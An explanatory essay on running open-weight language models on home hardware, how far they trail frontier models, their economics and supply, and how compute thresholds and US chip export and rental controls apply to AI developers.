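Memory usually decides whether a machine can run a model. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the weights again. They therefore need to be in memory that the processor can read very quickly, which for a gaming card means the memory on the card itself. The space they take up is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

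A model with a trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs 500 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB.

| Open-weight model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | 32 GB cards needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 14 GB | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 117 billion | 59 GB | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | 744 billion | 372 GB | 12 |
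| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 |

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. Hardly anyone has the 44 gaming cards at home that it would take to run it. For GLM-5.2, *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) suggests either a DGX Station (an Nvidia workstation that fits under a desk) or a server with eight professional graphics cards. A small company might buy one of these, but most households would not.

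Besides its weights, a model keeps in memory intermediate results for every token it has read or written, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that these results take about 7 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens, and that the supporting software takes another 2 GB. That leaves room for about 40 billion parameters on a 32 GB card, or 27 billion on a 24 GB card. Models that reason at length may write 20,000 tokens before they finish, which increases the memory needed for intermediate results to about 16 GB. By the same arithmetic, the 32 GB card then has room for only about 25 billion parameters.

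### How bigger models fit into the same memory

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each or fewer. Users can compress them further by rounding each weight to one of a smaller set of values, a method called quantization. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, but it needs a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit weight.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) estimates that 4-bit compression lowers an ordinary model's score on the Intelligence Index, a combined test score published by Artificial Analysis, by one to three points. This is a small loss, since the best laptop models scored in the high forties. The damage may be worse in long tasks. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) reports that local models used in a small software business sometimes made things up or repeated themselves endlessly. Both problems appeared most often when Ellis compressed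 a model enough to fit a consumer graphics card.

Mixture-of-experts models generate text faster because they use only part of the network for each token. A processor can't generate tokens faster than it can read the weights each token requires. For an ordinary model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 4-bit precision, that means reading about 40 GB per token. Apple's M4 Max laptop chip can read 546 GB a second, so it could generate at most 14 tokens a second, and in practice it generates 8 to 12. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is larger, but it uses only 5.1 billion parameters for each token and generates 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same laptop. The laptop still has to hold all 117 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

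One enthusiast used both techniques to fit DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, into 81 GB, instead of the 142 GB it would need at a uniform 4 bits. The enthusiast stored most of the weights at roughly 2 bits and kept the parts that process every token at 8 bits.

The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in May 2024 and the same amount two years later, but the top Intelligence Index score among open-weight models it could run rose from 10 to 47. Owners could therefore run far better models without buying more memory. These scores don't support the claim in *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* that intelligence increased 4.7-fold, because dividing one test score by another doesn't measure how many times more intelligent a model is.

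Osman, whose company helps people run models on their own machines, expects this to continue. In mid-2026 he predicted that a single 32 GB card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 within about 18 months. He cited a study of 51 models that found the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halved every three and a half months. His forecast fits that trend, since shrinking 744 billion parameters to 40 billion takes slightly more than four halvings, or about 15 months.

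Osman's prediction nearly came true within weeks, by one measure. Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B on 14 August, and Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that it was only one point behind GLM-5.2 on that index. Either progress was much faster than Osman expected, or the index misses much of what a larger model can do. Some evidence supports the second explanation. An earlier 27-billion-parameter Qwen model beat one with 397 billion parameters on some coding tests, but the larger model won several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning.

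### How far behind are open-weight models of any size?

The best open-weight models are usually too big for a home machine, so researchers measure how far open-weight models of any size lag behind the frontier separately from how far models that fit on a home machine do. They tend to find that the best open-weight model of any size is three or four months behind.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each major open-weight release, Raschka takes its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time, and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The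 gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it will grow by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

Other sources use different tests. Epoch AI compares scores on its own Capabilities Index, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Intelligence Index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) starts from METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in hours of human work, that models can complete half the time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes results from a test of whether models can reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

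| Source | Date | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | June 2026 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Computer security | 6–7 months |
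| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index | 3.1 months |

The general indexes give fairly similar figures for the gap, but it is wider on the two specialised tests. In security, defenders with closed models therefore have a longer head start than the general figure suggests.

A four-month lag can still mean a noticeable difference in ability. In May, Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla calculates that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models can.

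Public tests probably make open models look better than they are, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Across 17 tests in 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind the best closed models on tests with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. The private figure is also uncertain, because some of those tests were not fully private and some hosting companies may run open models with small faults that lower their scores. Developers may also train their models for the kinds of task that tests contain, which would make the gap in everyday work larger than either figure.

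All these measurements also leave out models that the leading developers can use themselves but have not released. The gap between a developer's own staff and an ordinary user of an open model is therefore wider than any public comparison can show.

### How far behind is a home machine?

The most careful study of home machines, published by Epoch AI in August 2025, estimated how far the best models that fit on one gaming card lag behind the best models of any kind. It fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time and measured the average gap between the lines in months. The lag was 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index, 7.4 months on a set of hard science questions, and 12.4 months in a contest where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warned that the real lag may be longer because small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests.

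That study is now over a year old, but newer scores are consistent with it. In February 2026, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters scored about 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, slightly below OpenAI's o3, which was released ten months earlier. *Qwen 3.8-27Bは実用十分か？* (2026), an article on the Japanese site Local Model Watch, reports a commenter's comparison on the same index, in which Qwen 3.8 27B scored 153 in August 2026, nine months after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 152. These figures are rough, since Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model can be ten points wide. They suggest that models that run on a home machine have been about twice as far behind the frontier as the best open-weight model.

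Mozilla measures the gap in points on the Intelligence Index instead of in months. In September, the best model that would run on one server was 10 points below the top model, and the best model for a single graphics processor was 23 points below. The 13-point drop from a server to a single processor was therefore larger than the drop from the frontier to a server.

Most questions don't need a frontier model. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 local models on about a million questions, half of them from real ChatGPT conversations. At least one local model gave a satisfactory answer to 88.7 per cent of the questions. By a different measure, the share that a local model could handle rose from 23.2 per cent in 2023 to 71.3 per cent in 2025.

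The 88.7 per cent figure is too optimistic for someone with one machine. It assumes the user always picks the local model that does best on each question. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 71.4 per cent and needs a machine with far more memory than a gaming graphics card. For the ordinary chat questions, an answer counted as satisfactory if it was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, which is itself an open-weight model. Every question needed only one reply, whereas much of the value of frontier models now comes from long tasks with many steps.

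People who use local models for long tasks disagree about how good the models are. In *Running local models is good now*, Boykis (2026) used them on a 2022 laptop to write and reorganise code, and estimated their accuracy and speed at about 75 per cent of a frontier model's. Ellis earned back the price of a professional graphics card in two or three months, but would not leave the local model to work unsupervised. Some users quoted by Local Model Watch found Qwen 3.8 27B comparable only to Anthropic's small Haiku models. One who designs radio and signal-processing systems found open models far behind on that work, and used them only for simpler jobs such as short scripts.

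### Running a model is different from making one

Owning a GPU that can run a model doesn't bring anyone close to being able to train one. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a strong open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. A single H100 running at 30 per cent of its peak would take about 620 years to do that. Finishing in 39 days would take roughly 5,800 H100s and cost about $15 million at the October 2026 rental price, which many companies but hardly any individuals could afford.

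People can take a model that someone else has trained and adapt it at home to their own documents or to a rare language, often with only one or a few chips. They usually can't rebuild it from scratch, even with enough money, because developers don't publish everything that went into it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

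The gap in training limits home users' independence because they can't create the next model. They can retrain parts of a model if they dislike how it answers questions about politics, but they have to wait for someone else to release a much more capable one.

### One copy and a fleet

Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, ran Qwen 3.8 27B on a high-end laptop and a small desktop machine. On its default settings, the model took 21 minutes to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. It generated about 25,500 tokens, most of them reasoning about the drawing, at roughly 20 a second. Running nonstop at that speed, it would generate about 1.7 million tokens a day.

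By comparison, SemiAnalysis reported in August 2026 that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Writing that many would take 23 million copies like Willison's, running without a break. This comparison understates what the home machine can do, because hosting companies usually count the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and reading is faster. But even ten million people, each running such a machine without a break, would generate only 17 trillion tokens a day.

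A developer's fleet is similarly large. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if a gaming card counted as a whole H100, OpenAI would have 1.7 million times as much computing power as someone who owns one card. Osman describes running about 15 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model on eight older gaming cards, or roughly two per card. At the same rate, OpenAI could run over three million copies.

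Data centres can probably serve many more requests than home users can with the same computing power, because they use their chips more efficiently. A chip serving one person has to read all the necessary weights from memory for each token it writes. A data-centre chip can read them once and use them for dozens of customers' requests at the same time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested chips on one question at a time and found that data-centre chips got at least 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of home chips running the same model. The data centre's advantage should be larger when it serves many customers at once.

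Local models make access to a capability much more equal, but how much work people can do with it still depends on how much hardware they have. For many purposes, this difference hardly matters. A person who wants to understand a medical letter or translate a contract needs only one good answer, and running a million copies of the model wouldn't make that answer much better.

Having less computing power matters more when people compete. A political campaign with ample computing power could write a separate message to every voter, while an opponent with one laptop could not. A local model also doesn't give much bargaining power to a worker whose employer has replaced the whole department with AI, since the employer can buy as many copies as it needs.

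In some conflicts, such as cyberattacks, a defender has to protect every machine, while an attacker needs to find only one that is still vulnerable. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. GLM-5.3 is too large to run on a gaming card, but the case shows that an attacker may not need a large number of chips. In such conflicts, access to the capability matters most, and having more computing helps the defender less than it would in business or politics.

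### What an owner gains

The main benefit of a local model is that its owner can fall back on it if a provider behaves badly. A developer can raise its prices, change its model or close an account, and a government can order it to do any of these. None of this affects a copy already downloaded. When a US government order took Claude Fable 5 offline for eighteen days in June 2026, people with local models could keep working. Local models also work without an internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who, with no signal, photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone.

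Privacy is the other common reason to run a model locally. Mikael (2026), a software developer who tried Qwen4 35B-A3B just after its release on 4 December, objects in *Local LLM Development is here?* to sending a company's private code to OpenAI. A hosting company can promise not to read what customers send, but people who run a model locally don't have to rely on that promise.

The argument that local hardware saves money is weaker. Mikael spends about $200 a month on a coding service. An RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 in 2025, would pay for itself in about a year if it could do all the same work and electricity were free. Ellis recovered the cost much sooner because the business had a steady use for the card. But several people quoted by Local Model Watch thought rising hardware prices made cloud services a better deal for anyone who doesn't use a lot of tokens.

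People who never run a local model can benefit from other people's ability to do so. A company has a reason to keep its prices down for simple work if customers can switch to running a model on their own hardware. Rival hosts of open models put more pressure on prices, because they also offer models that are too big to run at home. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model in September was three points behind the leading closed one and cost 60 per cent as much. This pressure is strongest for work that open models do well, and does little to limit what a developer can charge for something only its newest model can do.

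Hosted models may become more expensive despite competition. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while supply grew three- or fourfold. In August, DeepSeek raised the price of its output by between 2.3 and 4.6 times, the first time Mozilla had recorded an increase in an open model's list price. The increase would not have affected someone running a model on a card they already owned.

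### Who uses open-weight models?

Software developers use open models a great deal, but most also use closed ones. In a 2026 survey for Mozilla, which has long campaigned for open software, 79 per cent of developers said they used open models and 71 per cent closed ones. Half used both, and 29 per cent used only open models. The survey is weak evidence about the general public, who mostly use whatever chatbot is on their phone.

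Open models are easier to try than to rely on. In Mozilla's survey, they reached finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. When asked about obstacles, 27 per cent of the developers named the cost of computing, 26 per cent security, privacy or legal compliance, and 24 per cent maintenance. Only 17 per cent said the models were not good enough. Customers who leave a closed provider have to take over work that the provider used to do, so leaving is harder than one would expect from test scores.

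Many people who use open-weight models run them on someone else's chips. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, publishes each model's traffic. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models by volume had open weights, and that month an open model received the most requests for the first time. These users can switch between hosts, but they still need a data centre. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably use open models more than most people do.

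Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive business tasks, which companies run in large numbers and where price matters more than a small gain in ability. This would weaken the leading developers' hold on ordinary office work. It may also become common to answer easy questions on a local machine and send only hard ones to the cloud. Saad-Falcon and colleagues calculated that this could cut energy use, computing and cost by 60 to 80 per cent. Users would still depend on a cloud provider for the hard questions.

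### Who releases the weights?

Most of the important open-weight models now come from China. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key releases since the start of 2025, of which nine came from Chinese developers and one, gpt-oss, came from OpenAI. Of the eight earlier releases it lists, only two were Chinese. Seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten also come from China.

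Moonshot can't switch off a copy of Kimi that someone has downloaded, or see the owner's prompts. But it can decide not to release the next version. If everyone stopped releasing weights, a home model that was nine months behind the frontier would be 21 months behind a year later. It would still do everything it did before, but it would be less useful wherever its owner had to compete with people using newer models.

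Developers sometimes stop releasing their models' weights. Meta's Llama models dominated the early part of Lambert's list, but in April 2026 Meta offered its new model, Muse Spark, only as a service. Alibaba releases many small models that suit home machines, but it has not released the weights of its largest ones, such as Qwen3-Max.

Giving models away is also hard to fund. Mozilla reported in July 2026 that open models accounted for about a third of AI use but only 4 per cent of revenue. Osman, who wants more people to own their AI, accepts that developers need a reason to continue, and hopes that companies will shift spending from cloud subscriptions to open models and hardware. If they don't, the supply of open models will depend on developers with other motives, such as selling chips, attracting cloud customers or increasing their country's influence. Any of these motives could disappear,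 and users would have no say.

Local models also depend indirectly on closed ones, since distillation has helped the developers of open models to keep up.

Users who don't want a Chinese model can choose others, but these are usually weaker. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, and Raschka found that it led American open-weight models but was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. With 1.1 trillion parameters, Ergo needs about 550 GB of memory even at 4 bits. Among models that fit on a gaming card, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39 on the Intelligence Index in May, compared with 46 for Qwen3.6 27B. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) also lists releases from the American start-up Arcee AI, the Canadian company Cohere and India's Sarvam. A change of policy in Beijing alone would therefore not end the supply of open-weight models, although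 the best one available would probably be weaker for a time.

Running a model locally also requires a chip, which the owner has to buy from one of a few companies. Nvidia dominates the market for data-centre chips and designs the leading gaming cards. Manufacturers also decide how much memory home machines have. Apple, for example, kept the maximum for its best laptops at 128 GB through three generations of chips. But a manufacturer has less power over a card it has sold than a cloud company has over one it rents out. Osman still uses RTX 3090s, a 2020 design, to run models far better than any that existed when Nvidia made the cards. If Nvidia stopped selling to an owner, it would matter only when the card broke or a new model didn't fit on it.

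## Whom do today's compute rules bind?

Governments had two main kinds of compute rule in force in December 2026. Laws in Europe and California require developers to test or report on models trained with more than a set number of operations. American export controls restrict which companies and countries may buy advanced AI chips and, since November, who may rent them. The training thresholds place fairly light demands on a handful of rich developers, while the export controls can stop a foreign company from getting chips at all.

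### Three laws with a threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set their thresholds at 10^26.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
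| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

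Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. Developers who release a model under an open licence are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

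SB 53 requires anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold to publish a report when releasing it and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold, along with the original training run.

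New York's bill was originally broader than California's law. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a version that also covered models that cost about $100 million to train and some smaller ones that cost at least $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's.

None of these laws limits how many chips a company can own or how large a model it can train. Governments and the public learn more about what a few developers are doing, but the developers remain mostly free to decide what they do. California State Assembly staff described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, less than half a per cent of what it costs to rent the chips for a run of 10^26 operations.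 The EU's fines are a much more serious threat because they can reach 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover.

SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies some means of checking them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, supports this approach partly because the companies hold much of the technical expertise. The report's own staffing illustrates this, since one of its writers now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI.

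The federal government has opposed state laws on frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But states have continued to pursue them, and SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

### Why count operations?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the threshold as a first filter that identifies models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models should then determine what safety measures the developer has to take. A government might demand some precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, but it should drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary.

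The main advantage of compute as a first filter is that a developer can estimate the operations in a training run from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, before there is a model to test. A cloud company can check the estimate without seeing the developer's code. Because large training runs are expensive, a compute threshold also spares small developers. The threshold is hard to cheat because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a worse model.

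Other measures, such as a model's capabilities or number of users, are closer to what regulators care about, but nobody can measure capabilities before training or count users before release. Heim and Koessler would add such measures later in the process.

They are less sure which way a threshold should move over time. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But there is also a reason to raise it: chips get cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more developers, including many with little money and harmless models.

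*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26. Epoch AI similarly concludes that regulators will have to handle many models or keep raising their thresholds. Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. That would add only about 14 to 16 models a year. The regulator's workload would stay manageable, but a model dangerous enough to regulate in 2026 could be exempt in 2028 merely because others had become larger.

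### What the count misses

Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to base rules on. Small new models often beat much larger old ones. In one of Hooker's examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model, within a year. By the usual rule of thumb, the Llama model took about a fifth as many operations to train.

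Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what thresholds are for. If crossing the threshold only leads to a closer look, including some safe models does little harm. This is a good answer for models above the threshold, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below it, because those don't get a closer look.

By 2025 there were more ways for that to happen. Epoch AI and policy staff from Google DeepMind, whose models these rules cover, pointed out that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, had made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its law. Developers have since relied more on later stages of training, where each operation can improve a model much more than it would in pre-training.

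OpenAI's o1 is the clearest example. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made it by training GPT-4o further in reasoning, with less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. With this training and more time per answer, the model's score on a set of hard science questions rose from 48 to 77 per cent. Using the same compute for more pre-training would hardly have changed the score. The total number of operations therefore understates what such a model can do.

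Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because later training usually took about 1 per cent as much. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was about 14 per cent. Their recommendation was reasonable in 2024, but Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, and expected it might soon make up most of the total. SB 53 and the EU both count reasoning training, which is an improvement, although they give each operation in it the same weight as one in pre-training.

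Compute is harder to count for distilled models, which are small models trained on a larger one's outputs. They benefit from all the compute that went into the larger model, but rules typically count only their own training. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. The $5 million test in New York's original bill was meant to address this by covering models distilled from larger ones.

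Training-compute thresholds can't capture capability that comes from outside training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a Claude model a far better programmer by connecting it to external tools and databases.

### Frontier models under the threshold

According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. California's broader way of counting would therefore not bring these models above its threshold.

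Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer in California. Kaplan wrote only about "most" models, and a commenter replying to backslashN guesses that the largest, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26 operations. One such model is enough to require Anthropic to publish a safety framework. But SB 53 requires a report at release only for models above the threshold. If a new Claude model fell below it, Anthropic could sell the model to millions of people without reporting on it under SB 53, even if it set a new record in hacking. The company publishes safety reports on its models, but it could stop doing so for those below the threshold.

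SB 53 is therefore still a fair guide to which companies to watch, but a poor guide to which models. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations probably covers more of the Claude models, though some of those trained with "considerably fewer" than 10^26 could fall below it too.

Even the EU's threshold misses some important models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5, which each took roughly half that many operations to train. Both have open weights, so users can remove their safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's models fell outside California's law even though American government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

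A lower threshold would catch more of these models, but also more small companies. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, raised this objection to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations, saying that it was a hundred times below the compute of leading models and would give rich laboratories an advantage (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). His first claim is inconsistent with Kaplan's figures, which show that some leading models used less than a tenth of the compute he had in mind. His second is more plausible. At October 2026 prices, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $26 million in chip rental, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Months of mandatory testing might burden such a company, though a duty to notify the government hardly would.

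A law could instead regulate companies according to how much they spend. Reason Foundation describes a Michigan bill that would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Anthropic spent almost a hundred times the bill's annual threshold on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so better algorithms are unlikely to exempt it. Small companies would be exempt even if they trained a model very efficiently. This kind of law suits someone who worries mainly about powerful companies, but for someone who worries about dangerous models, it has much the same gap as a compute threshold.

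California will have a chance to reconsider. From 2027, its Department of Technology must report each year on whether the legal definitions still fit.

### Who may buy chips

In October 2022, the United States began to require licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A year later it added more kinds of machine to the rules and extended the licence requirement for machines to 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has also needed a licence to receive the chips in any other country, though it could still rent time on chips that someone else owned.

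The Biden administration tried to extend these controls to the whole world in January 2025, a week before leaving office. Its AI Diffusion Rule put countries in three groups. Close allies such as Norway and Ireland could buy chips with few restrictions, and China and some others remained almost completely cut off. Most countries, including some traditional allies, would have had a national limit on the computing power they could import.

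According to Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell's newsletter, an American cloud company could have got permission to build in most countries if it kept at least half of its computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside the allied group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country in the middle group. At Google's size at the end of 2025, the 7 per cent limit would have allowed about 350,000 H100-equivalents in Brazil. Companies from the middle group could have got higher limits by accepting American security requirements and human rights standards. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

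This would have given the US government a say in how much AI most of the world could run, and on what terms. Farrell reports that the aim was for the United States and its allies to always have more computing power than everyone else. The US government was already using chips this way with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were to remove Chinese technology from their data centres in exchange for chips.

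Farrell doubted that the plan would work. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had too few people and poor information. The United States can enforce financial sanctions because international payments pass through a few central systems that keep records, but nobody keeps a comparable record of where chips go. The plan also needed the support of the next administration, but in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

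The Trump administration then relaxed the controls on China itself. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers. BIS had presumed that it would refuse such sales, but from January 2026 it considered them case by case, on conditions that included independent testing of the chips, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The rule, published in the Federal Register, also required applicants to list any remote users from China and seven other places. These changes gave Chinese companies a chance to buy better chips and American officials more discretion over which companies got them.

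### Who may rent them

On 19 November 2026, the United States restricted rentals too. An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits.

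The limit is low, equivalent to about 760 H100 chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), computing power counts as significant above a "total processing performance" of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so each one counts for 15,840. Running at 30 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s would take fourteen years to perform 10^26 operations, but could train a model like DeepSeek-R1 in about seven months.

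Owners can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several sites, because data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies if owners change what they use the chips for after buying them. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. If they continue without one, they may face restrictions on future chip exports. This threat works because owners have to keep replacing their chips.

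The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, even if no Chinese company will use them. The diffusion rule would have set national limits for all five. They were then free of such limits for eighteen months, but now need Washington's approval again. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) emphasises the increased scrutiny of data centres owned by third parties.

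Companies headquartered in the United States are largely exempt from the requirement for these five countries, although the exporter has to report the sale. If Microsoft and a Malaysian cloud company both want to open a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, the Malaysian company needs an American licence to do so in its own country, while Microsoft may not need one. Local companies may struggle to compete, and the hyperscalers could gain an even larger share of the world's AI compute.

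The same rule formally abolished most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights. Foreign users of American models gained little security from this, because the government can also cut off their access by ordering a company to stop serving them, as Anthropic's customers learned in June.

BIS invited comments only when the rule took effect, and can change it without a vote in Congress. A foreign government that objects, such as Brazil's or Indonesia's, can negotiate, but it has no vote on the rule and no other supplier of comparable chips.

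### Have the controls held China back?

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was the first prominent evidence that the controls might not work. It performed about as well as leading American models. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the hardware used as 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules by slowing the connections between chips, but it was otherwise about as fast as an H100. The United States banned it in October 2023. This makes DeepSeek's success weaker evidence against the controls, because it showed that a good team could do a lot with fairly few good chips and that the first version of the rules was badly drafted.

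Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier since then, and their best open-weight model was about three months behind in December 2026. If the controls were meant to keep Chinese models years behind, they have failed.

The export controls have probably had more effect on how much AI Chinese companies can run. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, even including chips that evaded the controls. A developer with a tenth of the chips may be only a few months behind, but it can't serve as many customers or run as many experiments. The difference is also partly due to American companies spending far more, and nobody has measured the two effects separately.

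The new rule on renting may matter more, because Chinese companies have relied on foreign data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 report in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these centres entirely. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about two months after the first closed model of equal ability. If each of its major models starts two months behind and stays its best for six months, Moonshot is on average five months behind. With a year between releases, it would be eight months behind on average and fourteen by the end of each cycle. That would be a substantial delay, but the estimate relies on a company's forecast about its own work, and Moonshot may yet find other chips.

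China's own chips can't yet replace the ones it would lose. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall relative to Nvidia's, from about 4 per cent in 2026 to 1 per cent by 2028. Even then, Huawei would make about 70 per cent more compute in 2028 than in 2026 if Nvidia's output grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's total capacity recently has. The controls give Chinese customers a strong reason to buy Huawei's chips despite their weaknesses. Each purchase gives Huawei money to improve the chips and slightly reduces Washington's influence over the buyer.

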